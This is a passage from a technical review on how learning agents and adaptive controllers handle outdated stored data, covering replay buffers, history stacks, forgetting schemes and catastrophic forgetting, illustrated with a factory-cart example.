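The target's circular path makes this an easy case for labels. In the main experiment the target moved 0.5 radians per episode, so it completed a circle about once every 13 episodes. The agent met nearly the same conditions again and again, and the old records became useful each time those conditions returned. A motor that wears out and never recovers would not return to its earlier conditions.

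### Fingerprints for agents that learn together

When other agents cause the change, a much simpler label may be enough. Foerster and colleagues considered giving each agent its teammates' network weights as an extra input, but networks have far too many weights for this. They noticed that an agent only needs to distinguish the teammate policies represented in its buffer, which form a single sequence over training. Their label, called a fingerprint, therefore contains only the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration.

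In the factory cart example, records would show the second cart moving almost at random early in training and giving way at junctions later. With fingerprints, the first cart can learn the value of a junction at each stage of training and use the value for the current stage.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in StarCraft, a war game, with teams of three or five soldiers, each controlled by a separate learning agent. They fought equal numbers of opponents controlled by the game's built-in program. In every setting, agents did better with plain replay than without replay, even though the buffer mixed data from many stages of training. Without replay, the agents overfitted to their current policy once they explored less, and their value estimates for rarely visited situations became distorted.

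Fingerprints performed much better than plain replay for networks that saw only the current observation. The importance weights that Foerster and colleagues also proposed helped these networks only slightly. Late in training the policies were nearly deterministic, so most stored actions had very small weights and only a few records contributed much. Using the weights together with fingerprints gave no further gain.

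Fingerprints helped less when the networks had a memory of the episode, and not at all in the three-soldier game. These networks could often infer the stage of training from their observations. If teammates moved erratically, for example, the record probably came from early in training. Foerster and colleagues could predict the exploration rate reasonably well from such a network's internal state, even when it was trained without fingerprints. An explicit label is therefore most useful when the observations don't reveal the conditions.

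### Inferring conditions without retraining

An agent can also infer current conditions from its recent history, without retraining. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey, covers agents whose weights stay fixed after deployment. Before deployment, developers train a sequence model on many related tasks, sometimes using complete records of another algorithm learning each task. After deployment, the model's input, called its context, includes the current observation and a history of states, actions and rewards. The model adapts because this context changes.

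Old experience can mislead such an agent just as it misleads one that trains from a buffer. Run and Ding describe the ideal calculation as Bayesian, with the agent weighing each possible condition by how well it explains the context. If the calculation assumes the condition never changes, old evidence can outweigh new evidence.

On the ramp, the cart's wheels used to slip 10% of the time and now slip 40% of the time. Suppose the context holds 50 attempts from before the change, with 5 slips, and 10 from after it, with 4 slips. Each slip makes the slippery condition 4 times as likely relative to the dry one, and each attempt without a slip makes it two thirds as likely. The ten new attempts alone favour the slippery condition by $4^4 \times (2/3)^6$, or about 22 to 1, but all 60 together favour the dry condition by about 3,600 to 1. The agent would therefore be confident that the ramp is still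 dry, and more attempts from before the change would make it more confident.

Run and Ding therefore judge a piece of context by whether decisions are better with it or without it under current conditions. Age doesn't determine this, because an old record becomes useful again when its conditions return. Similarity doesn't determine it either, because a system that retrieves episodes resembling the present one may retrieve a record of a delivery to the same bay, from the same starting point, under the old payoff.

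They also criticise the usual tests, which measure performance on new tasks or improvement with longer context, because an agent can do well on both without being able to recover from a change partway through its history. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers and the effect of deliberately adding outdated context.

### Conditions the agent has never met

Labels are least reliable when conditions are new. Xie and colleagues expect LILAC to work under fast changes if they resemble earlier ones. Suppose the cart's encoder has learned from motors at various stages of wear, and then the drive belt snaps. The encoder will probably give the episode a label like that of a badly worn motor, and the policy will increase the current, which is useless without a belt. LILAC also keeps one label for the whole episode, so if the belt snaps partway through, the cart acts on the wrong label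 at least until the next episode begins.

Fingerprints have a related weakness. The current training iteration is always the highest that the network has seen, so the agent has to extrapolate its values slightly beyond most of its data. This works when teammates improve gradually, which is why Foerster and colleagues chose labels that vary smoothly. After an abrupt change, however, a smooth extrapolation reproduces the old values until enough new records arrive.

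The method also has trouble with local changes. If the payoff at bay A falls, the new label applies to the whole factory, but at first only records from around bay A have it. The records of the aisles and bay B are still accurate, but they all have the old label. The network has to extrapolate how those places behave under the new label, and it has no signal that they are unchanged.

An in-context agent is more limited because its weights can't change. If its training never included a broken belt, there may be no context that makes it respond correctly. A label-based agent can keep training. If its decoder's predictions have a large error under every existing label, the agent could treat that as a sign that the conditions are new. It would then have only the few transitions recorded since the change to learn from, plus whatever its network can generalise from older ones.

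## How do adaptive controllers keep stored data from misleading them?

After a change, an agent has few current records to learn from. An adaptive controller can often work with very few, because its engineers already know the form of the equations that describe the machine, and the controller only has to estimate some of the numbers in them while the machine runs. *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation for Adaptive Control* (Nezvadovitz, 2017) contrasts this approach with robust control, in which engineers fix the controller in advance and make its feedback strong enough for every value those numbers might take. A wide range of values requires strong feedback, which works the motors harder and amplifies sensor noise.

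Some adaptive controllers store and reuse past measurements, much as a learning agent uses a replay buffer, and outdated measurements can mislead them in the same way. Because the models in these controllers are simple, engineers can often work out exactly what goes wrong and prove what a fix achieves.

### Unknown numbers and known signals

Suppose two forces slow the factory cart: rolling resistance, which is the same at every speed, and drag, which grows with speed. If the motor gives a known push $u$, the speed $v$ changes at the rate

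$$\dot v = u - \theta_1 - \theta_2 v$$

The unknown parameters are the rolling resistance $\theta_1$ and the drag coefficient $\theta_2$. The total resistance is $y = u - \dot v = \varphi^\top\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 v$, where $\varphi = (1, v)$ lists the known signals that multiply the parameters. If the true parameters are $\theta_1 = 4$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, the resistance at speed 2 is 6.

The controller has to keep the cart at a desired speed $v_d$. Its tracking error is $e = v - v_d$, and its estimate of the parameters is $\hat\theta$. It sets the push to

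$$u = \dot v_d + \varphi^\top\hat\theta - Ke$$

which is the desired acceleration, plus the estimated resistance, minus a correction proportional to the error. A gradient law then adjusts the estimates:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\Gamma\varphi e$$

where $\Gamma$ sets the learning rates. If the cart is too fast, the controller has overestimated the resistance, so it lowers the estimates, each in proportion to its signal.

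This law removes the tracking error but may not find the right parameters. Suppose the cart always drives at about speed 2, both estimates start at zero, and the learning rates are equal. The signals are 1 for rolling resistance and 2 for drag, so the drag estimate rises twice as fast. The estimates settle near 1.2 for rolling resistance and 2.4 for drag, which together give the correct total resistance of 6 at speed 2, and learning stops because the tracking error is zero. At speed 4, however, these estimates predict a resistance of 10.8, while the true value is 8.

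To identify both parameters, the gradient law needs persistent excitation. This means that there is a length of time $T$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that, at every time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau)^\top d\tau \succeq \alpha I$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means that for every vector $z$ of length one, the integral of $(z^\top\varphi)^2$ is at least $\alpha$. Changing the parameters in any direction must therefore have a visible effect within every period of length $T$. At a constant speed of 2, raising $\theta_1$ by 2 and lowering $\theta_2$ by 1 has no effect on the resistance, so the condition fails. If the cart keeps alternating between speeds 1 and 3, the condition holds.

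Machines in normal use often don't vary their signals this much. Engineers can add test signals, but Glushchenko and Lastochkin (2022), in *Unknown Piecewise Constant Parameters Identification with Exponential Rate of Convergence*, warn that these can damage actuators and waste energy. Test signals can also interfere with the controller's task. For example, a cart that should hold a steady speed would have to keep speeding up and slowing down while the controller learned.

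### Learning from a history stack

Concurrent learning, developed by Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson around 2010, removes the need for constant variation by storing informative measurements. The controller keeps $N$ past readings in a history stack. Each reading $j$ contains the signals $\varphi_j$ and the resistance $y_j$ at that moment. The update law adds a term for these readings:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\Gamma\varphi e + k\,\Gamma\sum_{j=1}^{N} \varphi_j\big(y_j - \varphi_j^\top\hat\theta\big)$$

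The term in brackets is the measured resistance minus the resistance that the current estimates predict, and $k$ sets the weight of the stored readings. The controller applies this correction continuously, whatever the cart is doing.

The stack must satisfy a rank condition. The matrix

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\varphi_j\varphi_j^\top$$

must have full rank, which means that only one set of parameters fits all the readings. For the cart, two readings at different speeds are enough. A resistance of 5 at speed 1 and 7 at speed 3 can only come from parameters of 4 and 1. After taking both readings, the cart can return to a constant speed of 2 and still learn the correct values. The signals have to vary for only one limited period, which engineers call finite excitation.

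Nezvadovitz explains why this works with a Lyapunov function, a measure of total error that is zero only when every error is zero. If it always falls while any error remains, the errors must shrink. With the parameter error $\tilde\theta = \theta - \hat\theta$, the function and its rate of change are

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12\,\tilde\theta^\top\Gamma^{-1}\tilde\theta, \qquad \dot V = -Ke^2 - k\,\tilde\theta^\top A\,\tilde\theta$$

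The last term comes from the stack. Each stored reading satisfies $y_j = \varphi_j^\top\theta$, so the sum in the update law equals $A\tilde\theta$. Without a stack, this term disappears and $V$ stops falling once the tracking error is zero, even if the parameters are wrong. With a full-rank stack, the term is at least $k\lambda$ times the squared parameter error, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. If $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix, then

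$$\dot V \le -2\min(K, k\lambda)\,V$$

so the errors shrink exponentially. The argument uses $y_j = \varphi_j^\top\theta$ with the current $\theta$, so it holds only if the parameters are the same now as when the controller took every stored reading.

### Why old readings stay in the stack

The smallest eigenvalue of $A$, which for this kind of matrix is also its smallest singular value, measures how much information the stack holds about the direction it covers least. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) derives an error decay rate that grows with this eigenvalue, so its method selects readings that make the eigenvalue as large as possible. *Online Output-Feedback Parameter and State Estimation for Second Order Linear Systems* (Kamalapurkar, 2016) uses a similar rule. Once the stack is full, a new reading may replace an old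 one only if the smallest eigenvalue rises. The eigenvalue then never falls, so the guaranteed rate of learning never gets worse.

The following table shows the rule applied to a stack of two readings. The last column gives the longest time, in seconds, that the combined error can take to halve when $k = 1$ and $K = 10$.

| Speeds in the stack | Smallest eigenvalue | Time for the error to halve |
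|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.07 | 10.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.49 | 1.4 |

If the stack contains readings at speeds 1 and 3, the rule rejects a new reading at speed 2 but lets one at speed 4 replace the reading at speed 3.

The rule compares only the signals and ignores the measured resistance. Suppose the grease in the cart's bearings softens in spring, so that rolling resistance falls from 4 to 1. A new reading at speed 3 now shows a resistance of 4 instead of 7. But replacing the old reading at that speed with the new one would leave the smallest eigenvalue unchanged, so the controller discards the new one. If the cart never drives slower than speed 1 or faster than speed 3, the winter readings stay in the stack forever.

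Engineers call this a loss of alertness, where alertness is an estimator's ability to respond when the parameters it estimates change. Suppose the drag is known, so that rolling resistance is the only unknown parameter, and its signal is always 1. The stack has room for ten readings and contains nine when the grease softens. The controller adds one new reading, and the value that best fits the stack is

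$$\frac{9\times 4 + 1\times 1}{10} = 3.7$$

Once the stack is full, every new reading has the same signal as the stored ones, so none can raise the eigenvalue. The best fit therefore stays at 3.7, although the true value is 1.

The tracking term pulls the estimate towards the current value, but the stack of stored readings pulls it back. With $K = 10$ and $k = 1$, the two balance at an estimate of 3.67, and the cart runs 0.27 too fast as long as the stack stays the same. A controller with no stack would have removed this error.

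With two unknown parameters, a mixed stack can also spoil the estimate of the one that hasn't changed. Suppose the stack contains the winter readings at speeds 1 and 3, and in spring the cart drives at speed 4 for the first time. The controller measures a resistance of 5 and replaces the reading at speed 3 with this one. The old reading at speed 1 was also 5. The only parameters that fit both readings are a rolling resistance of 5 and a drag of zero, while both true values are now 1. Because these estimates fit the stack perfectly, the controller can't detect the error from the stored readings.

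Glushchenko and Lastochkin describe the same failure for several methods that store or accumulate data. If the data come from both before and after a change, the methods no longer track the true parameters, and their estimates are guaranteed only to stay within some limits.

Nezvadovitz points out that faulty readings can also look informative. Suppose a sensor records speed 6 when the cart is moving at speed 2. The smallest eigenvalue of a stack with speeds 1 and 6 is 0.65, higher than any in the table, so the rule accepts the faulty reading and then protects it from replacement.

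### Replacing the whole stack

One remedy is to build a second stack in the background and then switch to it. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2015), in *Concurrent learning for parameter estimation using dynamic state-derivative estimators*, introduced this method, called purging. The controller learns from the main stack while it follows these steps:

1. It adds new readings to the second stack until that stack is full. After that, it accepts a reading only if it raises the second stack's smallest singular value.
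2. It compares this value with the highest one that any main stack has reached, and waits until it is at least a set fraction of that record.
3. It checks that a minimum period, the dwell time, has passed since the last replacement.
4. It replaces the main stack with the second one, then empties the second stack and starts again.

The dwell time gives the errors time to shrink between replacements, since each replacement changes the update law abruptly.

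They designed purging for a different kind of bad data, early readings that may be wrong even though the machine hasn't changed. Calculating the resistance requires the cart's acceleration, which few machines measure directly. Their method estimates it with an observer, a program that infers unmeasured quantities from measured ones, and the observer's first estimates can be far off. Kamalapurkar (2017), in *Simultaneous State and Parameter Estimation for Second-Order Nonlinear Systems*, states the method's assumption that a newer estimate is at least as good as an older one.

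Purging should also help after the parameters change. If the grease softens while the second stack is partly full, the next main stack contains readings from both seasons. The following replacement removes the remaining winter data, provided nothing else changes in the meantime.

However, those replacements may never happen. If the cart drives at a constant speed, the second stack never reaches full rank and the old stack stays in use. One unusually varied trip can also raise the record so high that ordinary driving never matches it. A lower fraction in step 2 lets the controller replace the stack more often, but the new stack may be less informative and the controller may learn more slowly.

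Kamalapurkar and colleagues proved that the errors shrink to zero if the machine keeps providing enough variety to refill the stack. They also proved that if the variety ends after a finite time, the error stays below a limit that engineers can make as small as they like by raising the gains and choosing a long enough dwell time. In both proofs, they assumed that the true parameters are constant and left out measurement noise.

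The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two links and four unknown friction parameters. They compared it with concurrent learning that calculates derivatives numerically, and chose the best settings for each method over five runs. The steady-state error was 0.27, compared with 1.75 for the numerical method. With 20 times the noise variance, the errors rose to 0.46 and 17.55. The methods differed in how they estimated derivatives and in whether they purged, so the results don't show how much purging contributed. The friction parameters also stayed constant, so the test didn't measure alertness.

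### Detecting the change

A controller could also detect when the parameters change. Glushchenko and Lastochkin developed a method that estimates the times of these changes from incoming measurements, with an adjustable delay. They proved that after each change the parameter estimates converge exponentially to the new values, and that the method tolerates bounded disturbances. They also tested it in numerical experiments.

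The proof requires a minimum time between changes and enough variety in the signals after each change, including after the controller has detected it. Either the number of changes must also be finite or their size must shrink exponentially. Slow wear doesn't fit these conditions because the parameters are never constant.

An earlier method suits recurring changes. The controller keeps a separate model and history stack for each set of conditions and compares new measurements with the stored ones. If an existing model fits, the controller uses it again. Otherwise, it creates a new one. The cart could then keep its winter readings through the summer and use them again in December. But the number of models can grow indefinitely, and the controller has to update and store data for all of them.

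### Forgetting at one rate

Instead of storing separate readings, a controller can keep two running totals, an information matrix $M$ and a vector $c$:

$$\dot M = \varphi\varphi^\top - \beta M, \qquad \dot c = \varphi y - \beta c$$

The best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy $M\hat\theta = c$. Older data count for less. Data of age $\tau$ have a weight of $e^{-\beta\tau}$, where $\beta$ is the forgetting rate, so this method is called exponential forgetting.

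Exponential forgetting lets the controller respond to changes again, as long as the signals keep varying. In the one-parameter example, if the controller has been running for a long time, its estimate $t$ seconds after the grease softens is $1 + 3e^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ per second, the estimate falls to 2 after 11 seconds and to 1.1 after 34 seconds. A higher $\beta$ makes the estimate adjust faster but averages over less data, as a shorter window does.

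Exponential forgetting causes a problem called windup when the signals stop varying. Suppose the cart drives at a constant speed of 2 for 100 seconds. New readings keep renewing the controller's information about the total resistance at that speed, but not about how the total divides between rolling resistance and drag. The information about that split shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Least-squares estimators multiply each error by the inverse of the information matrix, so their estimate of the split becomes about 22,000 times as sensitive to errors. When the cart next changes speed, a small sensor error can push the estimates of rolling resistance and drag far from their true values.

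Variable-rate forgetting is meant to prevent this by slowing down when information is scarce. Pan and colleagues developed a version in 2019 that sets $\beta$ according to the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. Forgetting runs at its maximum rate when this eigenvalue is above an upper threshold and stops when the eigenvalue falls to a lower threshold.

Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues showed in *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) that stopping forgetting when the smallest eigenvalue gets too low can make the information matrix grow without limit. Their example uses thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2 and two signals that vary for the first second and then both stay at 1. After the first second, new data arrive only in the direction $(1, 1)$, so information in the other direction fades. When the smallest eigenvalue falls to 0.05, forgetting stops. Nothing then offsets the new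 data, so the largest eigenvalue grows by about 2 every second. After 1,000 seconds it is around 2,000, while the smallest is still 0.05.

The controller also loses its ability to respond quickly to parameter changes. Because forgetting has stopped, it gives equal weight to everything it has measured since then. If the sum of the two parameters changes after 1,000 seconds, new data take another 1,000 seconds to make up half of the total. Old data are diluted just as slowly in a replay buffer that keeps everything. A cart that drives all day at one speed would produce the same conditions.

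Ogri and colleagues considered a second rule that restores full forgetting when the largest eigenvalue gets too big. This keeps the matrix bounded, but forgetting still acts equally in all directions, so it also removes the little information left in the weakest direction. A single rate can't be both high in directions where new data keep arriving and zero where none arrive.

### Forgetting only where new data arrive

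Directional forgetting, which dates back to at least 1990, removes old information only in the directions that new data cover. For a single measured quantity, the version that Ogri and colleagues use is

$$\dot M = \varphi\varphi^\top - \beta\,\frac{M\varphi\varphi^\top M}{\varphi^\top M\varphi}$$

The controller updates $c$ in a matching way. If the current signals $\varphi$ lie along one of the main directions of $M$, the information in that direction fades at rate $\beta$, while the information at right angles to it doesn't fade. When a cart moves at a constant speed of 2, the controller therefore keeps updating its estimate of the total resistance at that speed and retains what it learned earlier about how the total divides into its parts.

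This is similar to the local-forgetting buffer, which deletes old transitions only near new ones, but one direction can include data from a much wider range of states. In the cart's linear model, readings at speeds 1 and 3 determine the resistance at every speed, so they can also replace old information from speeds the cart hasn't driven at recently.

Directional forgetting keeps information in directions without new data, whether or not it is still true. Suppose the cart has driven at speed 2 for a long time when the grease softens, and the cart stays at that speed. The total resistance falls from 6 to 3, and the controller learns this quickly. But it gets no new data about $2\theta_1 - \theta_2$, so it keeps the winter value of 7, although the true value is now 1. The estimates that fit the new resistance and this old value are a rolling resistance of 3.4 and a drag of −0.2. They give the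 correct resistance at speed 2, but a negative drag is physically impossible, and at speed 4 they predict a resistance of 2.6 instead of 5. The cart has to change speed before the controller can correct them.

Ogri and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of the information matrix stay between two positive limits, which rules out both windup and unlimited growth. They also proved that the tracking and parameter errors eventually stay below a limit. These results hold only if the signals vary enough in every direction during an initial period, then keep varying within a fixed set of directions and never leave it. A cart meets the second condition if it drives at exactly one speed or keeps varying its speed, but it may not if it changes speed only rarely and irregularly.

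The proofs don't show that the controller can respond to changes in the true parameters, because they assume those parameters are constant. Ogri and colleagues note that a constant forgetting rate would be enough to keep the information matrix within bounds. They vary the rate to help the controller respond to changes, but they tested this effect only in simulation.

### A simulated change in one coefficient

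Their test used a modified Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system with nonlinear damping. The controller wasn't given the form of the equations, only a list of 28 candidate terms, four of which belonged in the model. The signals varied richly for the first 100 seconds and less afterwards. Halfway through the 500-second test, the damping coefficient rose from 1.0 to 1.5.

The researchers also added a sparsity penalty of size $\lambda$ (not the eigenvalue above), which pushes each estimate towards zero unless the data support it. They compared directional forgetting with variable-rate uniform forgetting and with a history stack of up to 100 readings. The table gives the size of the final parameter error.

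| Penalty $\lambda$ | Directional forgetting | Uniform forgetting | History stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

Directional forgetting had the smallest error at every setting, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, its error was less than a tenth of either other method's. With each method at its own best setting, its error was 0.18, about half the history stack's 0.39, while the third method's was 0.92.

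The largest penalty harms the other two methods most because it pulls estimates furthest in directions with little information. For a single parameter with stored information $a$, the penalty moves the best estimate towards zero by $\lambda/a$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the shift is 0.05 if $a$ is 1 and 0.5 if $a$ is 0.1. When the damping changed, directional forgetting still had usable information in all 28 directions, the history stack in 26, and uniform forgetting in 10.

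Without the penalty, the evidence for alertness is weak. The damping coefficient appears in two of the four true terms, so the change moved the parameters by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. An estimator that had learned the original parameters perfectly and ignored the change would have finished with an error of 0.71, and directional forgetting finished with 0.69. Directional forgetting may have learned the new damping and made its errors in other parameters, but we can't tell from the total error.

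The settings also favored the parameters that changed. Ogri and colleagues gave a learning rate of 10 to the two parameters that depend on the damping and 1 to the other 26. An engineer who doesn't know which parameters will change couldn't set the learning rates this way.

Better parameter estimates didn't always lead to better control. For penalties up to 0.01, the history stack followed the desired path slightly more closely than directional forgetting did. Without a penalty, the history stack's average tracking error was 0.0366, compared with 0.0379 for directional forgetting. At the largest penalty, directional forgetting had the lower error, 0.0384 compared with 0.0573. The simulation didn't include measurement noise, which the researchers leave for future work.

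### Assumptions that deep reinforcement learning breaks

The proofs for history stacks and directional forgetting assume a model in which known signals multiply unknown parameters. A neural network learns its own signals during training, so a reading that is informative at one stage may be less informative later. Adaptive controllers can also use neural networks, but Nezvadovitz notes that the guarantee for a basic gradient controller is then weaker. A small tracking error is guaranteed to stay small, but not to disappear.

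Large networks are also a problem because the information matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. With 28 parameters, the matrix has 784 entries, and a computer can easily calculate its smallest eigenvalue. A network with one million parameters would need a trillion entries. The local-forgetting buffer avoids this by measuring distances between states, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with full rank.

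The stored data also differ. The cart's controller compares its predictions with a measured resistance, which doesn't depend on its current estimates. Q-learning bootstraps, so its targets change with the agent's own estimates, and the step in the Lyapunov argument that turns the sum over stored readings into $A\tilde\theta$ no longer holds. Agents that learn a model of the dynamics are closer to adaptive control because they compare their predictions with recorded next states.

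Some of the assumptions are restrictive even for simple machines. Ogri and colleagues assume that the effect of the control input is known and that the controller can influence every part of the state independently. Their method could therefore handle stiffer grease but not a worn motor, which changes how much force the same current produces. Kamalapurkar's 2016 method also estimates the effect of the input, but only for linear systems with constant parameters.

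Adaptive controllers and reinforcement learning agents both need data from the machine's current conditions. Controllers get it by varying their signals, and agents get it by exploring. A controller usually has to follow a given path, so engineers can choose one that varies enough, as Ogri and colleagues did for the first 100 seconds. An agent chooses its own path, so engineers have less control over how varied its data is.

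## When does replaying old experience help?

Old records are worth keeping if the agent still faces the conditions they describe, or if those conditions will return, as winter does. An agent that stops training on such records often loses what it learned from them, even if its new experience doesn't contradict them.

### How new training overwrites old learning

Because a neural network uses the same weights for many predictions, training it on a new record with error $\delta$ and learning rate $\eta$ changes its prediction for an old record by approximately

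$$\Delta Q(\text{old}) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla Q(\text{new})\cdot\nabla Q(\text{old})$$

The gradient $\nabla Q$ lists how strongly each weight affects a prediction. The dot product of two predictions' gradients is zero if the predictions depend on entirely different weights, and it can be large if they share weights. When they share weights, training on new data alone can make old predictions worse, and it does not correct those errors because it reduces only the errors on the new data. This loss of accuracy on old data is called catastrophic forgetting.

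Suppose the cart predicts a trip's energy use by adding three learned numbers, one each for carrying a load, climbing the ramp and driving in the cold. The true values are 4, 6 and 2. The cart starts with all three at zero and learns from two kinds of trip:

- Flat trips, with a load in warm weather, use 4.
- Winter trips, with a load over the ramp in the cold, use 12.

Gradient descent finds the nearest values that fit the data, which are 4, 4 and 4. In spring the cart makes only empty trips over the ramp, each of which uses 6. Training on these trips raises the ramp value to 6 and doesn't change the other two. The cart now predicts that a winter trip will use 14, although winter trips still use 12.

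If the cart replays its flat and winter trips alongside the new ones, the error on winter trips counteracts updates that would make the winter predictions worse, and only the true values fit all three kinds of trip. Replay then preserves the old predictions and also lets the cart find the true values, which it could not have found from the old or the new records alone.

### CLEAR: half new experience, half old

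Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, tested replay on three tasks in simulated 3D environments. One network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks were compatible. When a network trained on the tasks one after another, its performance on each fell as soon as training moved to the next.

Their method, CLEAR, trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. It corrects the replayed half for policy staleness with importance ratios, which it caps to limit their variance. It also adds two cloning losses for replayed steps:

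$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid h)\log\frac{\mu(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \big(V(h) - V_{\text{stored}}(h)\big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal state, $\mu$ gives the action probabilities when the network stored the step, and $\pi$ gives the current ones. The losses grow as the network's actions and values move away from what they were then.

The table shows the average reward over the whole run, which includes any periods of forgetting.

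| Training method | Searching for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR removed nearly all the forgetting, and most of the gain came from replay itself rather than from cloning.

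When CLEAR's buffer is full, it uses reservoir sampling to choose what to keep. It gives each stretch of experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers, so every stretch is equally likely to be in the buffer, whatever its age. In a run of 900 million frames, Rolnick and colleagues compared buffers of 450, 50 and 5 million frames. The scores on the keys-and-doors task were 18.13, 18.21 and 18.07. The smallest buffer held about one frame in 180 and allowed slightly more forgetting, perhaps because the network overfitted to so few examples.

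The new half of the data also matters. CLEAR learned a fourth task equally well wherever it was inserted in the sequence. When all the training data came from the buffer, the network learned the task less well the later it appeared, because it then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

In these tests, old records didn't contradict new ones. Rolnick and colleagues warn that preserving old behaviour could be harmful if, for example, the actions available in a task changed, and that such cases may need algorithms that forget selectively.

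The lasting fall in bay A's payoff from 4 to 1 is a case of this kind. A reservoir has the same stale share, on average, as a buffer that keeps everything. With half the training data new, the overall stale share is

$$q = \frac12 \cdot \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}$$

With $N_0$ at one million, $q$ falls to one third after 500,000 steps, against two million for uniform replay. If only a quarter of the data is replayed, $q$ starts at 25%, already below one third, so stale rewards alone can't keep the cart at A. The value-cloning loss would slow both recoveries because it pulls the estimate towards the old stored value.

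Rolnick and colleagues used this smaller share of replay on a series of Atari games. CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than Elastic Weight Consolidation, two methods that protect important weights but require information about when the task changes.

### Choosing which experience to keep

A random sample isn't the only way to fill a long-term store. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, gave a simulated car a small first-in-first-out buffer and a separate long-term memory, and compared four rules for filling the memory:

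- Surprise keeps the transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors.
- Reward keeps those with the largest discounted returns, positive or negative.
- Distribution matching keeps a random sample of everything so far, by reservoir sampling.
- Coverage discards the transitions with the most neighbours within a fixed distance.

The car learned to cross five kinds of intersection in turn, with 10,000 training transitions for each. It forgot earlier intersections with only a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 transitions, and also under the surprise and reward rules. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising transitions are the ones the network hasn't yet learned, which makes them a poor record of what it knows. Distribution matching and coverage both prevented forgetting and performed nearly as well as an unlimited buffer.

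Distribution matching did slightly better when each intersection got equal training. In another test, the car trained for 2,000 steps on a right turn and then 25,000 on a six-lane crossing. Coverage preserved performance on the right turn better, because only about 7% of a random sample of this history would come from the right turn, and a brief but dangerous situation could need a larger share.

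Coverage, like the local-forgetting buffer, limits how many records it keeps from each neighbourhood. But it doesn't delete the oldest record first, so records of the old payoff may stay in memory after the payoff changes.

Forgetting also occurs when the environment stays the same, as de Bruin, Kober and colleagues found in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention* (2016). Their simulated controller used electromagnets to position a steel ball and explored less as training went on. Its buffer held the ten latest episodes. From about episode 1,500, those episodes had so little variety that the controller got worse, even at the task it was practising.

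The researchers added a second buffer that spreads its contents over the possible states and actions. Once it is full, each new transition overwrites one from the most crowded region. The controller draws a fraction $\beta$ of its training data from this buffer and the rest from recent experience. Of the three values of $\beta$ they tried, 0.25 worked best, improving performance from both the usual starting position and others.

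Another experiment tested how widely training data should be spread by generating artificial transitions evenly across all states and actions, which is possible only in a simulator. Training on these transitions alone helped somewhat from unfamiliar starting positions but gave much worse results from the usual one. Training on an equal mix of artificial and ordinary experience worked best in both cases.

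*Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) concluded that no available method of selecting experiences worked in all situations, and offered guidelines for choosing one based on what engineers know about the control problem. For networks in general, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) found that examples a network learns quickly are less likely to be forgotten, and that the mix of quickly and slowly learned examples in a buffer has a significant effect.

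### How the score decides the verdict

Isele and Cosgun define the goal as a low average error over all the tasks so far. By this measure, an estimator that forgets old tasks is biased, because it follows the current task and never reaches the overall average. This goal makes sense for a car that will meet every intersection again. But if bay A's payoff has fallen permanently, the cart should follow the current payoff.

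Suppose the cart has delivered to A for one million steps at the old payoff and one million at the new one. A uniform sample of this history gives A a value of 2.5.

| Learned value of A | Average squared error over all history | Squared error now |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, from a uniform sample | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1, from new records only | 4.50 | 0 |

A value of 2.5 scores better on the historical average, but it sends the cart to the wrong bay. Uniform sampling scores well on this measure because it minimises that same average.

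If the old payoff returned at random on a fraction $p$ of the cart's future deliveries, the best single estimate for those deliveries would be $1+3p$. A uniform sample of history is therefore the right training set only if old conditions will be as common in the future as they were in the past.

The two scores conflict here because the same action in the same state has had different payoffs. The conflict largely disappears if the cart can tell the conditions apart. CLEAR's tasks were close to this case. Because they repeated, forgetting a task also lowered the agent's reward each time that task came back.

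Retaining old skills can slow the learning of new ones, even when the two don't conflict. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that in image classification, a large store of old examples greatly reduced forgetting but left the network less able to learn new tasks.

### How replay can increase forgetting

Replay doesn't always reduce forgetting, even if every record is still true. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear models in a setting where the data contain no noise, one set of parameters fits every task, and no single task has enough data to determine all the parameters. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) had already shown that such models can forget severely without replay.

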